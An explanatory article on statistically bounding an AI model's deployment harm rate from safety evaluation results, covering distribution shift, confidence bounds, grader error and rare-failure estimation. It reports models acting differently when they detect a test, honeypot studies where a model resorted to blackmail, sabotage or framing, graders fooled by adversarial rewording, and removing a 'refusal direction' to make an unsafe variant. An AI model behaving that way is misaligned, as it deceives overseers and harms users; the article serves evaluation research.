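# Bounding deployment harm from safety evaluation results with a modulus of continuity

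## The question and the terms it needs

In a safety evaluation, a developer or an outside body runs an AI model on a set of inputs and counts how often the output is harmful. Whoever decides whether to release the model needs to know how often it will cause harm once people use it. These two rates can differ widely. Transfer learning, the branch of statistics that studies how far results from one source of data carry over to another, relates them with a function that takes a failure rate in testing and returns the highest failure rate in use that is compatible with it.

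Suppose a model causes no harm on any of 3,000 evaluation prompts, and a decision-maker wants an upper bound on its harm rate in deployment. The bound must be low to be useful, because a model that answers ten million requests a day and causes harm on 0.1% of them causes harm 10,000 times a day. The evaluation result alone does not give such a bound. A sample of that size can miss a rare failure by chance, and the prompts came from a test suite, not from users. More prompts of the same kind would solve only the first problem.

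### Two distributions, one model

The evaluator tests a model h on inputs drawn from the evaluation distribution P. In real use, the model receives inputs from the deployment distribution Q. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026), a theoretical paper on transfer learning, uses that field's usual names, source for P and target for Q. An input can be a single message, a whole conversation or a robot's working shift, but it has to be the same unit under P and Q, since a conversation of twenty messages has twenty times as many chances to go wrong as a single message.

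A harm label is a rule that marks each output as harmful or not. The failure rate R_P(h) is the probability that h produces an output marked harmful on an input from P, and R_Q(h) is the same probability for an input from Q. Harm is probabilistic even for a fixed prompt, because language models generate text partly at random and can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next.

The label needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that developers' safety scores are hard to compare because they use different judges, threat models and numbers of attempts per test. Comparing P with Q has the same problem if the label changes between them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) guarded against this at OpenAI by fixing their automated graders'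 instructions before release and running the same graders on real traffic afterwards. The rates from before and after release still measure only what the graders flag, so both omit any kind of harm the graders miss.

Even with the label fixed, an unchanged model can have very different failure rates under P and Q. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that every input is either a plain question or a task in which the model uses software tools.

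| Category | Chance of harm per input | Share of P | Share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 0% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Tasks with tools | 5% | 0.1% | 20% |

Under P the failure rate is 0.1% of 5%, or 0.005%. Under Q it is 20% of 5%, or 1%, which is 200 times as high. The model would produce no harmful outputs on 3,000 prompts from P about 86% of the time, so the clean result in the running example is what we should expect. Only about three of those prompts would have involved tools.

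### What differs between a test and real use

The table changes only the mix of inputs. Developers often skew that mix on purpose, and Williams and colleagues note that they pick many test prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such a test can overstate the harm rate in ordinary use as easily as understate it. In other cases the skew comes from who wrote the questions. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) revisits a randomised trial in which language models named the right medical condition in 95% of cases when tested alone, and in 34% when members of the public consulted them. Replacing the doctors' test questions with questions written by patients, still one message at a time, lowered the 95% to 83%.

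The model's tools, the operator's standing instructions in the system prompt, and the length of the interaction also differ. In the medical case, going from one message to a conversation lowered the result by a further 19 points, from 83% to 64%.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) isolated the effect of surroundings more cleanly. It tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks that paired a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as a request to clear away a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task came in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm, and the information that reveals the hazard was available in all of them. Unsafe actions rose from 14% of episodes in chat to 47% in the simulator. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they rose from 2% to 80%. The three models with private weights showed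 no measurable rise, so the effect of surroundings differs between models.

Another language model labelled the chat answers, while fixed rules were used to determine harm from the simulator's state, and this difference could have distorted the comparison. Alt checked 50 of the model's labels by hand and disagreed with two, both for answers that the model had marked unsafe and he had not. Such errors raise the chat figure, so the true jump would be slightly larger than the reported one.

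Users also react to the model. They rephrase, argue, ignore good advice or come to rely on the model for things nobody tested. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points of the medical drop, from 64% to 34%, to people making the final decision themselves. They warn that the split between causes depends on the order in which one changes them, and that the numbers may not carry over to other cases. Because users react, Q depends on which model is deployed. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) writes the distribution of deployment data under a model h as D(h). It is less clear how much this matters for chatbots. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model's deployment and had a new model write only the next reply, which leaves out the user's response to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve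 their estimates.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it is in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that recognises every test but behaves no differently does not distort the results. Test designers still try to avoid raising suspicion. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two innocuous chores before it.

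The whole argument assumes that h stays the same between evaluation and deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the practice behind this assumption, in which developers freeze a model's weights, test it, release it, and test again at the next update. If a model kept learning from its users, R_P(h) would describe an earlier version of the model rather than the one in use.

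### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Statisticians sort these differences into two kinds. Write x for an input as the evaluator records it, P(x) and Q(x) for how often it occurs in testing and in use, and r_P(x) and r_Q(x) for the chance that the model's output on it is harmful in each place. Then

R_P(h) = Σ P(x) · r_P(x)  and  R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x) · r_Q(x),

where the sums run over all inputs. Covariate shift, a term that Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, trace to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000, is a change in which inputs occur while the chance of harm on each one stays the same. In symbols, P(x) and Q(x) differ and r_P(x) = r_Q(x). The formal definition in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) has the same two parts: different distributions of inputs, and a common distribution of outcomes given the input. Conditional shift is a change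 in the chance of harm on the same recorded input, so that r_P(x) and r_Q(x) differ. Both can happen at once.

Under covariate shift, an evaluator can reweight the test results to match how often each category occurs in use. In the invented example, this means raising the share of tool tasks from 0.1% to 20%, which would recover the correct 1% if the test included enough tool tasks. With only three, it recovers very little, because a model that fails 5% of the time will usually pass all three. Reweighting doesn't help under conditional shift, because the test measured the wrong chance of harm.

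Whether a shift is covariate or conditional depends on what the evaluator records as x. In the robot experiment, if x is only the task and its hazard, the same x led to harm more often in the simulator than in chat, so the shift is conditional. If x also includes the interface, the chance of harm given x may well be the same in testing and deployment, which would make the shift covariate. The problem is then that a chat test covers none of the robot inputs. Similarly, when a model behaves differently because it detects a test, the shift is in the inputs if x includes the cue that reveals the test, and in the model's behaviour on the same x otherwise.

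Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) ran into this limit in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* when measuring how much of a performance drop comes from each kind of shift. One can compare r_P(x) with r_Q(x) only on inputs that occur under both P and Q. They therefore measure conditional shift on a shared distribution, which puts most weight on inputs common under both, and count the steps from P to the shared distribution and from there to Q as changes in the inputs. In one of their examples, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people whose employment is hard for the model to predict, or people with the same recorded traits may have different chances of being employed there. The first problem calls for reweighting the old data, and the second calls for new data or better records.

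Covariate shift alone is not enough to account for differences between settings, at least in the social sciences. Jin and colleagues examined 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychological experiments as faithfully as they could. Prediction intervals that allowed only for differences in participants' recorded traits, such as age, gender and education, too often missed the result at another site. Test suites and public chatbots are not matched this carefully, so an evaluator who assumes pure covariate shift between them should have a reason for it.

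### What a modulus of continuity does

In ordinary analysis a modulus of continuity converts closeness of inputs into closeness of outputs. A function f has modulus ω if, for any two points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ω(|x − y|),

and ω(t) shrinks to zero as t does. The square root has the modulus ω(t) = √t. Two numbers that lie within 0.01 of each other have square roots within 0.1 of each other, and for numbers within 0.0001 the square roots lie within 0.01. Making the inputs a hundred times closer brings the outputs only ten times closer, and the modulus records that exchange rate for all pairs of points at once. A function with a jump has no modulus at all, since two points on either side of the jump can be as close as one likes while the outputs stay apart.

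For failure rates, the evaluation rate replaces the distance between inputs, and the deployment rate replaces the distance between outputs. The modulus, δ(ε), is the highest deployment failure rate of any model under consideration whose evaluation failure rate is at most ε. Suppose the clean run of 3,000 prompts supports, at 95% confidence, an evaluation rate of at most 0.1%. The bound on the deployment rate would be 0.5% if δ(ε) were 5ε, and about 3.2% if it were √ε. δ(ε) need not shrink to zero as ε does, so a model could have a perfect record in testing and a high failure rate in deployment, which is the counterpart of a jump in a function.

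### Guarantees, forecasts and rankings

A ceiling of this sort is a guarantee, so it has to hold, at a stated level of confidence, for every model the assumptions allow. A forecast is a best estimate of the deployment rate, judged by how close it usually comes. If the rate turns out to be 0.1%, many forecasters would be content with an estimate of 0.05%, but a guarantee that the rate would be at most 0.05% would have been false. Williams and colleagues aim at forecasts, and describe their method as making evaluation "a checkable forecast" because the developer can compare its predictions with real traffic after release.

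Ranking two models requires even less information, only which one causes harm more often. A ranking can be right even when both measured rates are badly wrong. For example, models that fail 1% and 2% of the time in testing might fail 10% and 20% of the time in use. But a ranking can also reverse between settings. In Alt's chat setting, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely less often than Claude Fable 5.2. In the simulator, DeepSeek acted unsafely 80% of the time, while Claude's rate stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting.

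The decision-maker with the 3,000 clean prompts has asked for a guarantee. Getting from the count to a ceiling takes five steps, and the test results enter only the first two:

1. Draw inputs from P, run the model, and count the outputs that the harm label marks as harmful (here 0 of 3,000).
2. Turn the count into an upper confidence bound ε on R_P(h).
3. State the model class H, the set of models that the evaluator's assumptions leave possible before looking at the results, and state how Q may differ from P.
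4. Work out δ(ε), or a number that is certainly no lower.
5. Conclude that R_Q(h) is at most δ(ε), with the confidence of step 2 and on the assumptions of step 3.

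## Bounding the failure rate on the evaluation distribution

Step 2 converts the count of harmful outputs into ε, an upper confidence bound on R_P(h) and the input to the modulus. ε is above zero even with zero harmful outputs in 3,000. The same problem arises in medicine when a trial produces no complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that zero events do not mean zero risk.

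### From a count to a bound

If a model fails on each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound U is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05,  so  U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 this gives 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the evaluator rules those rates out. The 95% describes the procedure. An evaluator who used it on many models would, in the long run, set the bound too low for at most 5% of them.

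When n is large, U is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the formula to software that reads financial documents and finds that a bound below 0.1% requires about 2,995 error-free trials, so the running example only just qualifies. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean prompts. At ten million requests a day, that bound would still allow ten harmful outputs a day, even if P and Q were identical.

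If x of the n outputs are harmful, the bound is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, k) · U^k · (1 − U)^(n−k) = 0.05,  summed over k from 0 to x,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. Clopper and Pearson published this exact binomial bound in 1934. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes it as a quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which most statistical software can compute directly. With 3,000 prompts, one failure raises the bound to 0.16%, three raise it to 0.26% and ten to 0.56%. The familiar margin of error based on the normal curve is no substitute, because with zero failures it has zero width.

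The 5% chance of error applies to a single bound. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that bounds on ten kinds of harm all hold can allow each a 0.5% chance of error (a Bonferroni correction). Observing no failures in 3,000 trials then bounds the rate of each kind of harm at 0.18%. A developer who tests twenty versions of a model and releases one that had no failures needs a similar correction.

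### Independent draws from P

These formulas assume n independent draws from P, so P has to be defined by a random sampling procedure, such as picking conversations at random from a log. The evaluator must also fix n in advance and keep the prompts away from anyone still adjusting the model. For this reason, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, which tunes the instructions of a safety filter, uses separate examples for tuning and certification.

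A list of prompts that experts picked by hand has no such procedure behind it. A run with no failures still bounds the average failure rate over new responses to those same 3,000 prompts, because the model samples each response independently. It does not bound the failure rate on prompts the experts didn't think of. We can define P as the list, which keeps the bound valid but leaves generalizing to other prompts entirely to the step from P to Q.

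Repeated prompts weaken the bound more. Test designers often write a few hundred templates and generate variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will usually refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are ten variants each of 300 templates, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, the effective sample is about 545 prompts, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. This figure is approximate and depends on a guess at ρ. Counting only one prompt per template is more cautious and gives a bound of 1%.

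Real test suites have this structure. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, contains 10,709 culture-specific prompts built from 1,452 underlying harms, so its main statistical test works on clusters of related prompts. If a model failed on none of the prompts, the bound on its failure rate would be 0.03% counting prompts and 0.21% counting harms. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) measured how strongly prompts cluster in several popular benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means strong clustering. Every benchmark scored above 0.6. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, scored 0.63, which indicates mild clustering by this measure.

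Sampling several responses to each prompt can also make it unclear whether a failure count refers to prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 held-out prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

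### Harm that the grader misses

People cannot read millions of outputs, so evaluators often leave the labelling to another language model, the grader. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and let f be the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

flagged rate = s · R_P(h) + f · (1 − R_P(h)).

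The last term cannot be negative, so R_P(h) is at most the flagged rate divided by s. If the grader flags none of 3,000 outputs, the flagged rate is at most 0.0998% with 95% confidence, and the bound on R_P(h) depends on s as follows.

| Share of harmful outputs the grader flags (s) | Bound on R_P(h) after 0 flags in 3,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100% |
| 98% | 0.102% |
| 87% | 0.115% |
| 74% | 0.135% |
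| 50% | 0.200% |
| 10% | 0.998% |

Published audits give some idea of s, the share of harmful outputs that a grader flags. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, human annotators labelled 500 outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had flagged 183 of the 186 outputs that the annotators called unsafe, or 98%. The audit in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) covered 270 outputs, and the grader missed 26 harmful ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 outputs. Its other figures imply that about 195 were harmful, so the grader missed about 13% of them and s was about 87%.

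Such a sensitivity is itself estimated from a small sample. Allowing for chance in both the 3 misses out of 186 and the 3,000 clean outputs, at a joint confidence of 95%, raises the bound from 0.102% to 0.13%.

This correction is modest so far, but it becomes large if sensitivity falls sharply on the outputs that matter, and there is evidence that it can. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the outputs could raise a grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset, and that adversarial changes led some graders to pass every harmful output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders with high scores on ordinary harmful content can fail on outputs produced under attack or by a different model. This is a problem when evaluating a very safe model, which produces too few harmful outputs to measure s on. The evaluator has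 to use a sensitivity measured on other models' failures, which may be cruder and easier to spot.

False alarms are easier to deal with. The SARSteer grader flagged 43 of 314 harmless outputs. At that rate, 3,000 harmless outputs would produce about 410 false alarms, which people can read and discard. Feng and colleagues instead estimate s and f from a small set of human labels and make the pass mark stricter to allow for the error in both. In their main illustration, they test whether a failure rate is below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from a grader. For a target of 0.1%, the uncertainty about f alone would make the result uninformative, and they warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare.

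### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even with a perfect grader, an evaluation can miss harm because it samples so few responses. An ordinary evaluation draws one response per prompt and records a pass or a fail, so it will usually record a pass when the chance of harm on that prompt, r_P(x), is small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable response to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced harm. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each, 74% of the requests produced harm at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

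That experiment took more than three million responses per model. To get the probabilities with fewer responses, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from a model that fails often and correct for the difference. The procedure has four steps.

1. Build an unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, take the average difference as a "refusal direction", and partly remove that direction while the model generates text.
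2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) or by handing over to the original after the first few tokens.
3. Choose the strength of these settings on a tenth of the requests, aiming for the estimate with the least random error.
4. Sample k responses from the unsafe version, and weight each harmful one by how likely it is under the original model relative to the unsafe version.

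Writing p_h(y) for the probability of a response y under the tested model, p_u(y) for its probability under the unsafe version, and harm(y) for a label of 1 or 0, the estimate is

r_P(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ harm(y_i) · p_h(y_i) / p_u(y_i).

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply with probability 1 in 100,000, and its unsafe version gives the same reply with probability 1 in 10. About a tenth of the samples from the unsafe version will then be that reply, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the weighted average is the correct 1 in 100,000.

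In tests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the reported overall savings were 10 to 20 times. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and fabricated facts, each tested on 20 leading questions.

The result is an unbiased estimate, so its errors average out over many runs, but the estimate from any single run can fall well below the true value. This happens if the tested model has a way of failing that the unsafe version rarely reproduces, because the few responses that would carry large weights never appear in the sample. The comparison with ordinary sampling could not rule this out for the rarest failures, since it left out requests for which none of 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful. The method also needs the model's parameters and a reliable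 grader.

A precise failure rate for one request is a poor guide to the rate for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rephrase each request 25 times without adversarial intent. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that another model, Phi-4, would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. An estimate of R_P(h) therefore has to average r_P(x) over many prompts from P. Angell and colleagues also tested whether one set of requests predicts the worst case in another. The predictions were good, but they made both sets by randomly splitting the same pool of rewordings.

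### Bounds that hold with certainty

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sought a sound bound, meaning one that always holds, not just with high probability. They treat all possible responses to one fixed prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Their algorithm repeatedly extends the most promising partial response, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's activations align with a harmful direction. When the harm label marks a partial response as harmful, the algorithm adds that response's probability to a running total and stops extending it. This is valid because, under their definition of harm, no continuation can make a harmful partial response harmless.

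The total can only omit harmful responses, so it never exceeds the true probability. If the harmful direction guides the search poorly, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the total is still a valid lower bound. The bound covers only what the label counts as harmful, and in most of the experiments the label was a list of forbidden words.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that Llama 3.2 3B answers one request for bomb ingredients with a probability of at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and placed the probability only between 0 and 5.2%. But a sound bound can also be very weak. On a request about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, sampling put Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence, while the search proved only that it was above 5 in 10^16.

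The larger problem for bounding deployment harm from test results is that ε must be an upper bound on the failure rate, and this method gives only a lower bound. It can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but never that it is safe. The upper bounds that Nazeri and colleagues report are ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds from sampling.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's response to a prompt is harmful. The program divides the total probability of all responses into a harmless part, a harmful part and an unresolved part. The lower bound is the harmful part, and the upper bound is the harmful and unresolved parts combined. The program always works next on the most probable unresolved text, which the paper proves is the fastest way to reach a given precision.

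The upper bounds are still high. On 300 adversarial prompts meant to elicit toxic text, with responses limited to 32 tokens, the bounds put the chance of toxicity for the best of five models between 9% and 32% on average. Each prompt took about two minutes of computing, and longer responses take more time. Wadhwa and colleagues also draw prompts at random and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number they certify as risky, which gives another lower bound. With 95% confidence, every model they tested would leak a private email address more than 10% of the time in at least 42% of the adversarial settings. Counting the prompts certified as safe would give an upper bound, but their experiments allow a "safe" prompt up to a 10% chance of harm, a hundred times the target in the running example.

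### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method for addressing the gap in scale between a test and a deployment. It uses each query's "elicitation probability", the paper's term for r_P(x) for a particular behaviour. In a deployment with many queries, much of the risk comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test set will probably contain none of them. The method therefore extrapolates from the test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

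They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for a broad family of distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ becomes roughly a straight line for high scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

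log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives a forecast of the worst query among n. With 1,000 test queries, the line covers the worst 1% to 0.1%. It is then extended to the worst 0.001%, which occurs on average once in 100,000 queries.

To test this, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The misses were large enough that the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve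 to all the scores was off by 2.4 powers of ten.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n responses is harmful. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful response, because small probabilities add up over a large deployment.

These are forecasts in the sense of the previous section. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, which is good for a forecast but far too often for a 95% guarantee. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking that would have cost too much.

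Jones and colleagues state that they studied growth in the number of queries but not shifts in their distribution. They note that attackers adapt to a model and that users take it into new settings. Every method in this section has the same limit, since each describes risk only on prompts from P or on single prompts that someone chose. In the invented example with tool tasks, R_Q(h) would still be 200 times R_P(h) even if the evaluator had unlimited prompts from P and a perfect grader.

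## How high deployment risk can be when the evaluation failure rate is low

To turn ε into a limit on R_Q(h), the evaluator needs the modulus δ(ε). Hanneke and Kpotufe (2025), in *Adaptive Sample Aggregation in Transfer Learning*, call it the weak modulus of transfer and define it as

δ(ε) = sup { excess Q-risk of h : h in H, excess P-risk of h ≤ ε }.

Here sup stands for supremum, the lowest number that no member of the set exceeds. For a finite set it is the maximum.

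### Excess risk and the raw failure rate

A model's excess risk is the distance between its failure rate and the best rate in the class:

excess P-risk of h = R_P(h) − inf R_P(h′), over all h′ in H,

where inf (infimum) is the counterpart of sup for the lowest value. The excess Q-risk is the same with Q in place of P. Learning theorists prefer this measure because some errors are unavoidable, for instance when the data contain wrong labels. For a release decision it can mislead. If every model in H fails at least 2% of the time in deployment, a model that fails 3% of the time has an excess risk of only 1%.

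The two measures agree if H contains a model that never causes harm, because both infima are then zero. One example is a model that refuses every request, provided that the harm label does not count refusals. Adding this model to H cannot raise the supremum, because its deployment failure rate is zero. From here on, H includes such a model, and δ(ε) refers to raw failure rates. If the label counts some refusals as harm, such as when a user describes a medical emergency, the evaluator can still define δ(ε) with raw rates, but theorems about excess risk no longer apply as stated.

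Hanneke and Kpotufe's paper has circulated since August 2024. By October 2026 its title had changed to *Help Me Help You*, and its emphasis had moved from unifying older measures of distance between P and Q to what data from both can achieve together. In every version, the subject is learning. An algorithm receives labelled examples from P and perhaps some from Q, then picks a predictor from H, and the theorems bound that predictor's excess risk under Q.

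Certifying a model that a developer has already trained is therefore an adaptation. The definition still applies, because it covers every h in H, however it was chosen. Bounding the failure rate also becomes easier. A learner uses the data to choose among many predictors, so its ε has to allow for all of them and grows with the richness of H. An evaluator tests one model, fixed in advance, so the binomial bound on its failure rate does not depend on H.

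### Why the bound needs a class of models

The evaluator needs a bound because they don't know the tested model's deployment rate, and many different models could have produced the same clean result. H contains these models, and the supremum covers the case where the tested model is the worst of those that fit the result. If each model is plotted as a point, with R_P on the horizontal axis and R_Q on the vertical axis, then H is a cloud of points and δ(ε) is the height of the highest point whose R_P is at most ε.

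The invented example, in which tool tasks make up 0.1% of P and 20% of Q, shows how much δ(ε) depends on H. The table gives δ(ε) under four assumptions. An ε of 0.1% requires 3,000 clean prompts, and an ε of 0.01% requires about 30,000.

| What the evaluator assumes about harm | δ(0.1%) | δ(0.01%) | Limit as ε goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on plain questions, at most 5% on tool tasks, equally likely in testing and use | 1% | 1% | 0% |
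| Any chance on either kind of input, equally likely in testing and use | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Never on plain questions, any chance on tool tasks, which may differ between testing and use | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any chance on either kind of input, which may differ between testing and use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that fails on every tool task has an R_P of exactly 0.1%, so 3,000 prompts without a failure do not rule it out, and its R_Q is 20%. Assuming that no model fails on more than 5% of tool tasks lowers the ceiling on R_Q to 1%, but this assumption does not come from the test results. If the chance of harm on tool tasks can differ between testing and use (a conditional shift), testing ten times as many prompts does not lower the ceiling.

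Models with equal test results and very different deployment results occur in ordinary practice, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting predictors did about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, but their results diverged on stress tests, which test behaviour that such data do not cover. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out results, because it then returns one of them more or less by accident.

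They studied predictive performance in an earlier generation of systems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar for the safety of language models. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Further training on about 85 million tokens of similar scenarios, with well-reasoned responses, lowered this rate to about 1%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma also lowered it to about 1%. But on a separate automated audit, the model trained on advice showed less misaligned behaviour than the one trained on honeypots.

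A released model had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in audits that used situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The audits are also tests, so they only roughly approximate Q. Still, training on scenarios that resemble the evaluation can lower R_P without lowering R_Q much, so an evaluator who knows that a developer has done this has little reason to leave models with a low R_P and a high R_Q out of H.

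### The combined guarantee

Let U be the 95% upper confidence bound on R_P(h) that the evaluator computes from the count. If H contains the tested model h, then

Pr( R_Q(h) ≤ δ(U) ) ≥ 95%.

The proof starts from the fact that R_P(h) is at most U in at least 95% of evaluations. In those evaluations, h is one of the models over which δ(U) takes the supremum, so R_Q(h) is at most δ(U). This second step adds no further chance of error, because H, P and Q determine the function δ before the test begins. Hanneke and Kpotufe also note that δ(ε) never falls as ε rises, since raising ε can only add models to the supremum. The guarantee therefore still holds if an evaluator replaces U with a larger value, for instance to allow for a grader that misses some harm.

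The 95% covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the tested model lies outside H. Suppose the evaluator assumes that no model fails on more than 5% of tool tasks, but the tested model fails on 30% of them. The stated ceiling on the deployment failure rate is then 1%, while the true rate is 6%. The evaluation may not reveal the mistake, because the model would still get through 3,000 test prompts without a failure about 41% of the time.

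An evaluator who knows only H, P, Q and that R_P(h) is at most ε cannot guarantee an upper bound on the deployment failure rate lower than δ(ε). For any b below δ(ε), the definition of a supremum implies that H contains a model whose evaluation failure rate is at most ε and whose deployment failure rate is above b. The evaluator cannot rule out that this is the tested model, so b might be too low.

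This is close to a tautology, because δ(ε) is by definition the highest rate that fits the evidence, so any lower ceiling would exclude a rate that also fits. Hanneke and Kpotufe write that the weak modulus "trivially captures" the situation without target data. Their result for learning is not trivial. They consider all pairs P and Q whose weak modulus stays below a given curve, and prove for classification that no algorithm can guarantee much better than the smaller of two numbers: what can be achieved with the data from Q alone, and the height of the curve at the ε achievable with the data from P.

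For certification, the definition is useful mainly because it puts everything statistical into ε and everything else into H, P and Q, where critics can dispute it. The bound is the tightest possible only for someone who knows nothing but ε. A full test record also shows which prompts the model passed, and an evaluator who has seen it pass 3,000 tool tasks can rule out candidate models that the overall failure rate alone would not.

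### Lower and upper pivots

As ε shrinks towards zero, only models with a nearly perfect evaluation record remain. Hanneke and Kpotufe call the lowest excess risk in deployment among them the lower pivot, and the highest the upper pivot. Formally,

lower pivot = lim inf { R_Q(h) : h in H, R_P(h) ≤ ε }  and  upper pivot = lim δ(ε),

with both limits taken as ε goes to zero (and "lim inf" meaning the limit of the infimum). With a finite H, they are the lowest and highest deployment rates among the models that never fail under P.

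The upper pivot is the limit of δ(ε) as ε goes to zero, and δ(ε) never drops below it. If the upper pivot is positive, more evaluation data therefore cannot push the ceiling on deployment risk below that value. The last column of the table above lists the upper pivots. Two of the assumptions give the same ceiling of 20% after 3,000 clean prompts, but further testing of the same kind is worth paying for under only one of them. That assumption has an upper pivot of zero, so more clean prompts can lower the ceiling, whereas the other has an upper pivot of 20%, which the ceiling has already reached.

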